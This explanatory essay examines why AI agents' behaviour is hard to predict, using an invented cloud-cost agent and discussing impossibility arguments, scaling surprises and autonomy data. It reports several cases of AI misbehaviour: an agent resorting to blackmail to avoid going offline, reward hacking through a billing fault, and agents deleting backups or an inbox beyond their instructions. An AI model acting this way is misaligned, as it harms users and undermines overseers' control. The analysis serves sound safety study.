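# Why the behaviour of AI agents is hard to predict: capability, autonomy and misalignment

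## What it means to call an agent unpredictable

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, usually with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Companies use agents to write software and deal with customers, but developers cannot always predict what their agents will do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, one of the recurring gaps in current knowledge is that even developers often find it hard to predict how general-purpose AI models acquire new abilities and why they behave as they do.

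Three properties affect how hard an agent's behaviour is to predict: what it can do (its capability), how much it does before a person checks it (its autonomy), and how far its aims depart from what people want (its misalignment). People also use the word "unpredictable" for several different situations that call for different remedies.

### How an agent works

Suppose a company rents its servers and storage from a cloud provider for $50,000 a month. A manager gives an agent access to the company's cloud account and a single instruction, to cut the bill by a fifth without slowing the website. The agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to produce text of its own. Ordinary software, often called a scaffold or harness, passes information to the model and carries out the commands the model writes.

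The agent runs in a loop of observing, choosing and acting. The scaffold first places the latest billing report in the model's input. The model then writes some reasoning and a command, such as one to list every server that has had no traffic for thirty days, and the scaffold runs the command in the cloud account. The list of idle servers goes back into the model's input, and the model uses it to choose the next command. The loop may repeat a dozen times or several thousand, until the model reports that the job is finished or a preset limit stops it.

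A chatbot given the same request would have returned a list of suggested savings, and the manager would have read it before anything happened. An agent's mistakes can build on one another before the manager sees them. If it misreads a label on turn four and classes a payment server as a test server, every later turn starts from that error. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists this accumulation of errors over many steps as one of five features that set agents apart from earlier systems. The others are access to outside systems through tools, long stretches between human checkpoints, interactions among several agents that nobody could infer from studying each alone, and situations the designers did not anticipate.

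### Capability, propensity, misalignment and autonomy

Researchers in this area have no settled vocabulary, so the distinctions between concepts matter more than the labels. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns in its glossary that different authors use "non-equivalent definitions" of the same terms.

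Capability is what a system can achieve when it tries, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. The cloud agent is capable of moving old files to cheaper storage if it can write a script that does so without corrupting them. It may also be capable of deleting all the company's backups with a single command. Whether it would do so if keeping them meant missing its savings target is a matter of propensity. An engineer could know that the agent is able to delete the backups without knowing whether it would.

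Misalignment is a systematic difference between what a system aims at, or tends to do, and what its developers or users want. The *International AI Safety Report* likewise defines it as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. The cloud agent would be misaligned if it treated reducing the bill as its whole job and deleted backups whenever they were the easiest thing to cut, but an agent that deletes a backup once because two folders had similar names has made a mistake. The definition does not require malice, and it does not specify whose wishes count. For example, the manager might be content to see customer records move to a cheaper country, while the customers would object.

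*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) discusses a case that shows why capability and misalignment need separate names. An agent turned to coercion and blackmail after reasoning that it could not advance its assigned objective if it were offline. It had identified its goal correctly but, on this analysis, failed at "respecting limits on how goals should be pursued". Greater capability alone would not have made it respect those limits better.

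Autonomy is how much a system does, over how many steps and with what permissions, before a person checks it. At low autonomy the cloud agent proposes each change for an engineer to approve, while at high autonomy it holds administrator rights and runs from Friday evening to Monday morning. The model can be identical in both cases, so people partly decide how autonomous a system is. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study that varied the autonomy of AI systems in experimental scenarios, treats autonomy as continuous and as having several dimensions, including how far a system directs itself and where people deploy it.

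The *International AI Safety Report* uses a similar division to explain how people might lose control of an AI system altogether. This would require sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. The environment includes the system's access and permissions, which overlap with autonomy, and how critical the surrounding systems are. An agent with full access to a hobbyist's web page could have the same autonomy as one with full access to a hospital's records, but their actions could have very different consequences.

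### Predictable to whom, from what, and in how much detail

Suppose the agent runs over the weekend, and on Monday the bill is down by a fifth and the backups are gone. Was that unpredictable? The manager had no inkling of it. An engineer who had watched similar agents at work might have bet on it. The answer depends on who is predicting, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) turns that dependence into a definition. Take a family of forecasters $\mathcal{F}_b$ with a limited budget $b$ of data, computing power and time. The unpredictability $\mathbb{Q}$ of a system is then the smallest average error that any forecaster in the family can achieve. In its simplest form:

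$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat{p} \in \mathcal{F}_b} \mathbb{E}\left[ S\big(\hat{p}(V \mid i, s, u),\, v\big) \right]$$

Here $i$ is the task, $s$ the system and $u$ the user. $V$ is how well things turn out, such as whether the result is correct or safe, and $v$ is the value that actually occurs. The forecaster $\hat{p}$ assigns probabilities to the possible values of $V$, and $S$ is a penalty that grows as the forecast gets worse. A bigger budget can lower $\mathbb{Q}$ without any change in the agent. The paper gives the example of six imaginary self-driving systems that have the same average score, 62.5%, but differ in how predictable they are. For two of them, a single fact, how winding or how foggy the road is, predicts success well. For two more, predicting success requires both facts, and for the last two, no simple formula based on these facts predicts it well.

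How well someone can predict an agent depends as much on their information as on their skill. The manager has only the instruction she typed, while the engineer may also have logs of earlier runs, and the developer knows something about the training. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines an observer who has only a record of past behaviour. An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can use the record to rule out at least one of its possible decisions, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The paper proves that both kinds of predictability can be lost. If the agent learns that something in its surroundings has changed, but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, because in the worst case the agent could interpret the change in any way. For example, the cloud agent might be told that prices will change next month, but not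 by how much. The logs might still support a reasonable guess about what it will do, since ruling out a decision is a stricter standard than judging it unlikely.

Predictions also differ in their level of detail. One might try to predict the exact action (which command the agent will issue on turn 212), the kind of action (whether it will delete things or only shrink them), or the final outcome (whether the bill will fall and the website stay up). It may be possible to predict one of these but not the others. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the examples of Deep Blue in chess and AlphaZero in Go, whose developers did not know which move would come next but correctly predicted that the program would try to win. The paper quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on the "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes" in intelligent systems,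 which distinguishes them from a random number generator.

Game programs, however, are an easy case at the middle level. The physicist Aguirre (2025) notes in *Keep the Future Human* that a top chess program may make moves no human could predict, but it will generally do nothing except play chess. General-purpose systems, by contrast, can surprise people both in the areas where they operate and in the kinds of things they do there. For example, the goal of "cutting the bill" does not rule out the cloud agent asking the provider's sales team for a discount or changing a colleague's access rights.

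Safety rarely requires predicting an agent's exact actions. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that one needs to know whether a system's behaviour will tend to bring about outcomes within some target set, such as "no customer data lost". Predicting every output would defeat the purpose of having the system. They also reject the claim that good goals make prediction unnecessary, because nobody can simply look up the goals a system acquired in training, and working them out seems to require predicting what the system will do. Their argument is persuasive, but it leaves open how coarse a prediction can be and still help keep people safe.

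### Four situations that share one word

People who call an agent unpredictable may mean that it behaves differently each time. If the cloud agent ran ten times on identical copies of the account, it might start with idle servers in seven runs and with storage in three. Language models normally generate output partly at random, so some variation, which statisticians measure as variance, is expected. This variation means that even a forecaster who knows the exact probability of each outcome cannot eliminate forecasting error. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best possible forecaster says "70%" before every toss and still averages 0.21 on the Brier score, a standard measure of error where zero is perfect.

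Other behaviour is unforeseeable, meaning that no method available at the time could have predicted it. On turn 900, the cloud agent might find a fault in the billing system that even the provider does not know about, and use it to store files for free. Nobody could have predicted that specific action, but one could well have guessed more generally that an agent told to lower a number might exploit errors in how the number is calculated, which researchers call reward hacking.

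The lost backups belong in a different group, behaviour that was foreseeable but that nobody foresaw. Anyone who had listed what the company pays for, and asked whether the agent might cut each item, would have come to the backups within minutes, but no one made the list. Behaviour is unforeseen if people did not think of it, but it is unforeseeable only if they could not have thought of it with the means they had. For legal liability, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes asking whether a harm was predictable "by any available and conceivable diligent method", whatever the designers had in mind. The distinction can blur in practice. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) traces the risk from unpredictability to what Yudkowsky named "unforeseen instantiation", people's inability to anticipate every scenario an agent may meet. Each scenario might be easy to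 foresee on its own, even if nobody would have the patience to go through them all.

Finally, someone may have foreseen the behaviour exactly. Suppose the engineer warned in writing that the agent would target the backups, and the manager let it run anyway because restricting its permissions would have taken a week. The company needed to act on the forecast it had, and a better one would not have helped. Both this case and the one where nobody made the list count as predictable but unwanted behaviour, because people do not want the behaviour and could have foreseen its general kind from the system's aims, training or incentives.

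Whether people can predict a behaviour is therefore separate from whether they want it. Under the formula for $\mathbb{Q}$, a system that always produces the worst possible outcome has an unpredictability of zero. The cloud agent's behaviour could be predictable or unpredictable, and wanted or unwanted, in any combination.

| | Wanted | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable** | It shuts down idle test servers. | It deletes backups, which cost money and which its instructions do not protect. |
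| **Not predictable** | It finds that two departments have been paying to store the same data, and merges the copies. | It uses an unknown billing fault to store files for free. |

People buy agents in large part for the behaviour in the lower left cell. If the manager could have predicted every saving, she could have made the savings herself. Which cell a behaviour belongs in also depends on the observer and the level of detail. The deletion of the backups belongs in the top row for the engineer but in the bottom row for the manager.

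In this invented example, the agent was able to delete the backups, went unchecked for about sixty hours over the weekend, and had an aim that took no account of the backups. Real incidents raise the same questions. How do capability, autonomy and misalignment combine to produce behaviour that people did not expect? Can anyone say how much each contributed, if removing any one of them might have saved the backups? Does unwanted behaviour matter more when nobody could have foreseen it, or when somebody could have foreseen it but nobody prevented it?

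## How greater capability makes an agent's actions harder to predict

Suppose the company replaces its cloud agent with a more capable one but keeps the instruction, the permissions and the aim the same. The engineer who could guess what the old agent would do may predict the new one less well. One reason is that a more capable agent has more ways to reach its goal. Several writers have argued for a stronger claim, that people cannot, even in principle, reliably predict an agent much more intelligent than themselves. The evidence for this is weaker, and each of their arguments proves something narrower.

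### Predicting every move

In 2019 Yampolskiy offered a proof by contradiction about a superintelligence, by which he means a system smarter than any person. A proof by contradiction assumes the opposite of its conclusion and shows that this leads to an impossibility.

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions, by doing whatever they predicted the superintelligence would do.
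3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. No person is as smart as a superintelligence, so the supposition is false.

*Vingean uncertainty*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that anyone who could predict each move of the chess program Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict every move. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor rejected it on the grounds that nobody could write such a story.

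The proof shows only that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. Someone might still predict 99 out of every 100, and Yampolskiy says that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. The third step also does not account for tools. An engineer who is bad at chess could learn each of Deep Blue's moves in advance by running a second copy from the same position, provided the program involves no randomness. She and her computer are jointly as good as Deep Blue, but if the proof counts them together, it no longer limits what people can predict with the right equipment.

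The proof also doesn't establish how much harder a stronger agent is to predict than a weaker one, which a company choosing between two agents would like to know. Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the difference between what an observer believes before and after seeing an action. As a rule of thumb, he takes surprise to be proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. He doesn't derive the rule, and chess shows that it can't hold for every kind of prediction.

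### Knowing who will win

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* imagines a weak chess player watching the former world champion Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. The spectator's best guess at either grandmaster's next move is whatever looks good to him, so he would guess the same way for both. His belief that Kasparov is stronger changes only his prediction of the result.

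A thought experiment in *Vingean uncertainty* shows more clearly how predicting an agent's moves differs from predicting the result. An observer assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make. If there are twenty legal moves and she has no idea which is best, she gives each 5%. A second program, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random according to her probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet she should expect to lose to Deep Blue and could well beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she suspects that it has found something she missed, whereas she would conclude that the same move by RandomBlue was probably a blunder.

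Greater skill can therefore make an agent's moves harder to predict but the result easier to predict. Predicting the result depends on some conditions, which the essay illustrates with a drive to the airport. A visitor who doesn't know the city can't predict any of the turns her friend will take, but she is confident that they will reach the airport. She knows that her friend wants her to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the streets. With an AI agent, it is often doubtful that the agent wants what its user wants, and even a correct forecast of the result may leave out what matters. The manager of the cloud agent could have correctly predicted that the bill would fall by a fifth without foreseeing that the agent might delete the backups to achieve it.

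A reader commenting under the essay objected that none of this is special to intelligence. A thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable, but when the heating comes on depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The comparison is fair, but a thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, so nobody has to worry about how it will reach 20°C.

### Capturing the agent's model of the world

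Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect a general trade-off between intelligence and predictability, because an intelligent system is good at predicting. The idea is more definite when put in terms of the agent's model of its environment, meaning whatever inside the agent represents how the world will respond to its actions.

1. To act well in many different situations, an agent needs a good model of its environment.
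2. A more intelligent agent has a better model.
3. The agent's actions depend on what its model predicts.
4. Anyone who wants to predict the actions must therefore capture the model, which gets harder as the model improves.
5. A less intelligent observer has a worse model, and a worse model cannot reproduce the predictions of a better one. A sufficiently intelligent agent is therefore unpredictable to that observer.

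Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards, has a standard way to write the third step. In situation $s$, an ideal agent follows the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest value:

$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_{\pi} v_\pi(s), \qquad v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R_{t+1} + \gamma\, v_\pi(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s \right]$$

An agent that plans ahead can compare policies, or rules for choosing actions, by the total reward it expects from each, with later rewards counting for less. To calculate that expectation, it needs a model of which situation is likely to come next. If the model improves, a different policy may have the highest expected reward. For example, a cloud agent that works out that computing is cheaper at night may start moving jobs to those hours, and an observer who doesn't know about the night rate won't expect the change.

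Unlike Yampolskiy's proof, this argument applies to gradual improvements as well as to superintelligence. Its last two steps are weak because they assume that whoever has the "better model" overall also knows more about each particular thing. Predictive skill is often much more uneven. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested AI models on scientific advances that came after the models' knowledge ended. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 identified the mechanism behind an advance 79.2% of the time on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would have scored 25%. On yes-or-no questions about future advances, it was right only 49.1% of the time. A person who knew no science could have scored 57% by always answering "no", which is higher than any of the frontier models scored.

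That experiment was about science, but the same unevenness could help someone predict what an agent will do. To predict one kind of action, an observer needs only the parts of the agent's model that bear on it. The engineer knows less than the cloud agent about storage prices and server loads, but she can still correctly predict that it will target the backups, because she knows that they cost money and that nothing in the instruction protects them.

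### Predicting one's own decisions

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who consider predicting behaviour a more basic problem than alignment, also make an argument about deliberation, the weighing of reasons before a decision. They define a safety-prediction algorithm, roughly, as a fairly simple procedure for predicting whether a system's behaviour will lead to unacceptable outcomes.

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty.
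2. If there were a safety-prediction algorithm for a sufficiently intelligent agent, the agent could use it to predict with certainty the results of those deliberations that affect safety.
3. So there can be no such algorithm.

The first premise rests on intuition, as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit. To find out what an agent will decide, one has to go through its reasons, and a reason that comes up late may change the answer. This doesn't make decisions random. Someone with detailed knowledge of a person's brain might be able to work out whether he will have pasta or ratatouille for dinner, but the calculation would take far more work than it takes him to decide. Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011), a collection of short answers to that question, includes a related, older argument that anyone who could predict their own actions could deliberately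 do something else. Unlike Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument, it requires an agent willing to defy the prediction.

The second premise assumes that a safety algorithm must be simpler than the agent, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent can use any mechanism much simpler than itself. Developers might try to build an agent that can't run the algorithm. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this ad hoc, since nobody knows how to make a flexible learner that can't learn one particular simple thing. But an agent capable of running the algorithm might still not have it. A developer could keep it on a computer the agent can't access, though it is unclear how long this would work against an agent skilled at breaking into computers. Developers might also use a predictor more complex than the agent, but it would have to lack general intelligence, or someone would need to predict its behaviour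 too.

The most important reply is that predictions don't have to be certain. People often make good guesses about their own decisions, such as whether they will have ice cream for dinner, and the two authors accept that their argument doesn't rule out such forecasts. They answer that when the stakes are high, a probabilistic forecast needs a provable margin of error, which no current method provides for systems likely to be generally intelligent. That requirement is reasonable for an agent that could cause a catastrophe, but it seems excessive for one that tidies up a cloud account.

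Another argument is based on the good regulator theorem of 1970, which states that a system that controls another must be a model of it. A predictor good enough for control might then be as complex as the agent and just as hard to trust. But the predictor may not have to copy the whole agent, since a thermostat controls a room with only a very crude model of it.

### What the halting problem rules out

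Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) builds on this result by showing that a perfect safety checker would amount to such a procedure.

1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a given program, running on a given input, will harm people.
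2. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$. Write a new program that runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and, if $T$ finishes, goes on to do something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if $T$ halts on $I$.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether $T$ halts, whatever $T$ and $I$ may be.
5. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

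The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't settle whether a particular real agent is predictable. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that, by the same reasoning, no general method can decide whether a program will behave like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators. Jaime Sevilla and John Burden develop the objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The proof concerns a checker that can handle arbitrary programs, whereas an engineer wants to know about a particular one. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is quite predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) also notes that the result covers only arbitrary programs.

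Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that engineers can verify software from a restricted class, such as programs that schedule trains, but they assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on inputs as complicated as the state of the world. Sevilla and Burden reply that developers could design an AI system not to execute arbitrary subroutines. Being able to run any program also doesn't mean actually doing so. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people choose their calculations for reasons. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still put the burden of proof on developers, because language models can simulate any program and nobody has a promising way to build a highly intelligent system that can't.

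Even if all the assumptions hold, a good but imperfect checker remains possible. Alfonseca and colleagues say that in the best case its error rate could be arbitrarily small, though never zero. The proof also works equally well for short, unintelligent programs and for intelligent ones, so it can't explain why a more capable agent should be harder to predict than a less capable one.

### More ways to reach the same goal

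None of these replies makes prediction easy in practice, and the CSER response itself warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences. A more capable agent is harder to predict partly because it has more strategies to choose from.

A weak version of the cloud agent might only be able to list idle servers and switch them off. The engineer could write down everything it might do on one page. A stronger version could also compress files, move jobs to cheaper regions and rewrite slow parts of the website's code. If an agent has five workable options on each of ten turns, there are $5^{10}$ possible sequences, or about 9.8 million. With ten options on each turn there are ten billion, more than a thousand times as many. These figures overstate the problem, since a capable agent will reject most sequences as inferior, and many of the others differ only in the order of their steps. But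 the engineer has to know which sequences the agent will reject, and that takes some of the agent's own skill.

Some strategies won't be on her list. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. Yampolskiy quotes his definition of a *strongly* uncontainable agent, which can use facts that people don't know to form strategies that they wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. The cloud agent's use of an unknown billing fault would be a modest example.

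An agent doesn't have to be smarter than people to surprise them in this way. Yampolskiy also quotes the suggestion that a system could be less competent than a human overall and yet search among solutions that humans have difficulty handling. The agent surprises its designers when it uses a strategy they didn't think of. Greater capability tends to make this more likely, because it gives the agent more strategies without helping the designers anticipate them.

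People may still be able to predict some aspects of the agent's behaviour. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on physical processes whose details nobody can work out without simulating every step. Some of these processes can still be predicted at a coarser level of description. Similarly, an engineer who cannot list the agent's strategies may be able to predict that most of them will involve storage, because storage makes up most of the bill.

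### Surprise at new abilities

Listing an agent's strategies requires knowing what it can do, and developers have often been wrong about that. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of this problem. A language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as developers increase the model's size, training data and computing power, but specific abilities could appear much more suddenly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. The paper compares this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than a particular day.

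The way researchers score a task can make a jump in capability look more abrupt than it is. Suppose an answer has three digits and a model gets each digit right independently of the others. If its accuracy per digit rises from 20% to 43% and then to 93%, the share of completely correct answers rises from 0.8% to 8% and then to 80%. A forecaster who tracked accuracy per digit would have had some warning of the jump to 80%.

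An ability can also stay hidden after training until someone gives the model an input that brings it out. Ganguli and colleagues cite the game AI Dungeon, which ran on a version of GPT-3 adapted for fantasy role-play. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic, so a product apparently built for one purpose gave them access to everything GPT-3 could do.

Those models are now far out of date, but predicting specific abilities is still difficult. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tested a common formula for extrapolating from small models to large ones:

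$$y = a\, e^{cx} + b$$

Here $x$ measures how badly a model predicts a sample of text, $y$ is its score on some task, and researchers fit $a$, $b$ and $c$ to results from smaller models. Of 46 tasks from an earlier study, only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped suddenly, fluctuated a lot or followed no trend. The pattern could also depend on the set-up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, followed a clean curve in one study and an irregular one in another, although the two studies used some of the same training text. The 39% comes from one earlier study's models and tasks, so it may not apply to other systems. Better techniques might also overcome the problem, according to the paper.

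According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), task accuracy often follows a simple curve in controlled experiments, but noisy scores and differences in training methods frequently break the pattern in realistic settings. Models trained with similar amounts of computing power can also perform very differently, because the later stages of training often bring out latent abilities. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which looks for a more flexible way to extrapolate, still describes reliable prediction on specific tasks as a challenge.

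Performance averaged over many tasks improves more regularly. *BRIDGE* (2026) measures tasks by how long they would take a person, and estimates that the length of task that leading models complete half the time doubles about every six months. A manager could infer from this trend that next year's agent will handle jobs roughly four times as long, but not whether it will be able to find faults in a billing system.

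Human forecasters have also had trouble predicting AI capabilities, mostly because they expected too little progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a large tournament in which participants predicted, among other things, language models' scores on three tests. Experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that models reached. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had assigned 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert's expected date for high-level machine intelligence became 13 years earlier, moving to 2047, between surveys one year apart.

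An even larger surprise came in mathematics. In August 2026, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Anthropic's model Claude could not prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. The proof ran to 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm that every step was valid (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The evening before the news broke, someone at dinner had asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether such a proof was still several years away (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Yudkowsky said that forecasters had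 still put the date at 2035 a week earlier (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

People had long said that AI might one day prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the surprise was mainly about timing. But timing can be crucial for safety. If a company leaves a weakness in its systems because no agent can exploit it yet, it is relying on a forecast of when agents will be able to, and it would be exposed if they could do so nine years earlier than forecast.

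### Where capability makes behaviour more regular

On easy tasks, greater capability can instead make an agent's actions easier to predict. An addition problem has only one right answer, so a model that gets fewer than 1% of three-digit additions right might answer 412 + 305 with almost any number. A model that gets 80% right will usually answer 717, which anyone who can add can predict.

This also counts against the argument that predicting an agent gets harder as its model of the world improves. To predict what an agent with a wrong model will do, an observer has to know how the model is wrong, but if the model is right, the observer may only need to know the same facts. *Vingean uncertainty* makes a similar exception for very simple, closed domains, where people may already know the best way to play. In noughts and crosses, for instance, a weak player might put its mark anywhere, while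 a perfect player will always block its opponent's line of two unless it can win at once.

Greater capability can make the cloud agent easier to predict on routine jobs. A weak agent might misread the traffic figures and shut down a server that customers are using, while a stronger one would shut down only the idle servers every time. Whether larger models are more consistent than smaller ones has to be tested, and the answer may depend on how hard the task is. A harder job, such as cutting a whole company's bill by a fifth, has no single best solution that the engineer could look up. People also tend to give more capable agents harder jobs, so an agent that has become completely consistent on last year's tasks may spend most of its time on tasks where nobody knows what it will do.

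## How autonomy adds to the uncertainty

The engineer can predict the cloud agent much better when it has to propose each change for approval. She then only has to foresee its next step, and if she guesses wrong, she finds out before the agent makes the change. Over an unsupervised weekend, she would have to foresee thousands of steps with no chance to correct her forecast along the way.

### What gives an agent more autonomy

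An agent has more autonomy when it takes more steps between checks, has broader permissions, is given a vaguer instruction or works in a more open environment. Permissions limit what an agent can do, so one that can only read billing reports can't delete a backup, however long it runs. The instruction "switch off these six servers" can be read only one way, whereas "cut the bill by a fifth" leaves the agent to decide which costs matter. In a test copy of the account, the same command always has the same result, but in the live account colleagues start new servers, prices change and customers send emails that the agent may read.

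Agents still seem weak at jobs that require judgment. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress remained fast on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a scale of five levels, each defined by the role the user plays. The table applies this scale to the cloud agent. The table's wording for the top two levels follows the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the scale to grade risk.

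| Level | The user's role | How the cloud agent would work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The engineer plans the work and calls on the agent for help, such as a list of idle servers. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They plan together and divide the tasks. The engineer can take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the engineer for her knowledge and preferences. She can pause it or request changes. |
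| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only before specified risky actions, such as deleting data. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone and the engineer can only monitor it. |

Feng and colleagues regard the level of autonomy as a design decision, since a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action. Their scale mostly measures how often a person is involved. They count an agent's tools as part of its "agency", its capacity to act, so a program that does sums all day without supervision has high autonomy but low agency. Two agents at level 5 could therefore differ greatly in how much damage they can do. Level 4 also depends on someone listing the risky actions in advance. If the list includes databases but not backups, the manager's backups will be no safer than at level 5.

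### How long agents run unattended

Most stretches of unsupervised work are short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, worked for a median of around 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. But the longest stretches grew quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell back somewhat. The rise was smooth even when new models came out, so greater capability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Anthropic suggests that regular users had come to trust the agent and were giving it more ambitious work.

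New users let Claude Code act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many of them were still watching even though they no longer approved each step.

Anthropic also looked at individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and found less human involvement on harder tasks. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of actions had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. People therefore tend to check less when they are least able to predict what the agent will do. Claude Code partly made up for this by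 stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These figures cover only one company's models, end in early 2026, and rely on Claude's own classification of the tasks.

METR's "time horizons" measure an agent's capability, not how long it runs. An agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours has an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert four hours. The agent is typically several times faster than the expert on the tasks it completes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Even a model that capable could be used in a product that stops for approval every minute.

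### Why forecasts get worse as a run goes on

If an agent has three reasonable options at each of 20 steps, there are $3^{20}$ possible sequences, or about 3.5 billion. Greater capability tends to add options at each step, while greater autonomy adds steps, and adding steps has the larger effect. Doubling the options from three to six would multiply the number of sequences by about a million, while doubling the steps from 20 to 40 would multiply it by about 3.5 billion. If an engineer checks the agent after every five steps, she has only 243 sequences to consider before each check, and she knows where the agent is starting from each time.

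The sequences also diverge, because each action changes what the agent sees next, and two runs may end up with nothing in common except the instruction. Suppose that in one run the cloud agent happens to look at servers first. It finds an idle one, learns that the team that owns it is moving to a new system, and spends the night helping speed up the move. In another run it starts with storage and finds a folder of old backups.

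In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested one way an early difference can grow. They gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. They then edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were just as susceptible. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not fix the problem, but models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have it, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

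The effect may therefore matter less for agents built on models of that kind. But reasoning can't undo errors that have already changed the agent's surroundings. If the cloud agent has deleted a server by mistake, the server is still missing on the next turn.

Long runs are also harder to predict because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is called the context window, and the text within it serves as the agent's working memory. When the record of a run gets too long, the scaffold has to drop or summarise the older parts. An instruction the manager typed on Friday, such as "ask me before deleting anything", may be missing from a summary made on Saturday. This apparently happened to an agent that deleted much of a user's email inbox. If the engineer predicts the agent's behaviour from that instruction, the prediction may be wrong because the agent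 no longer has it.

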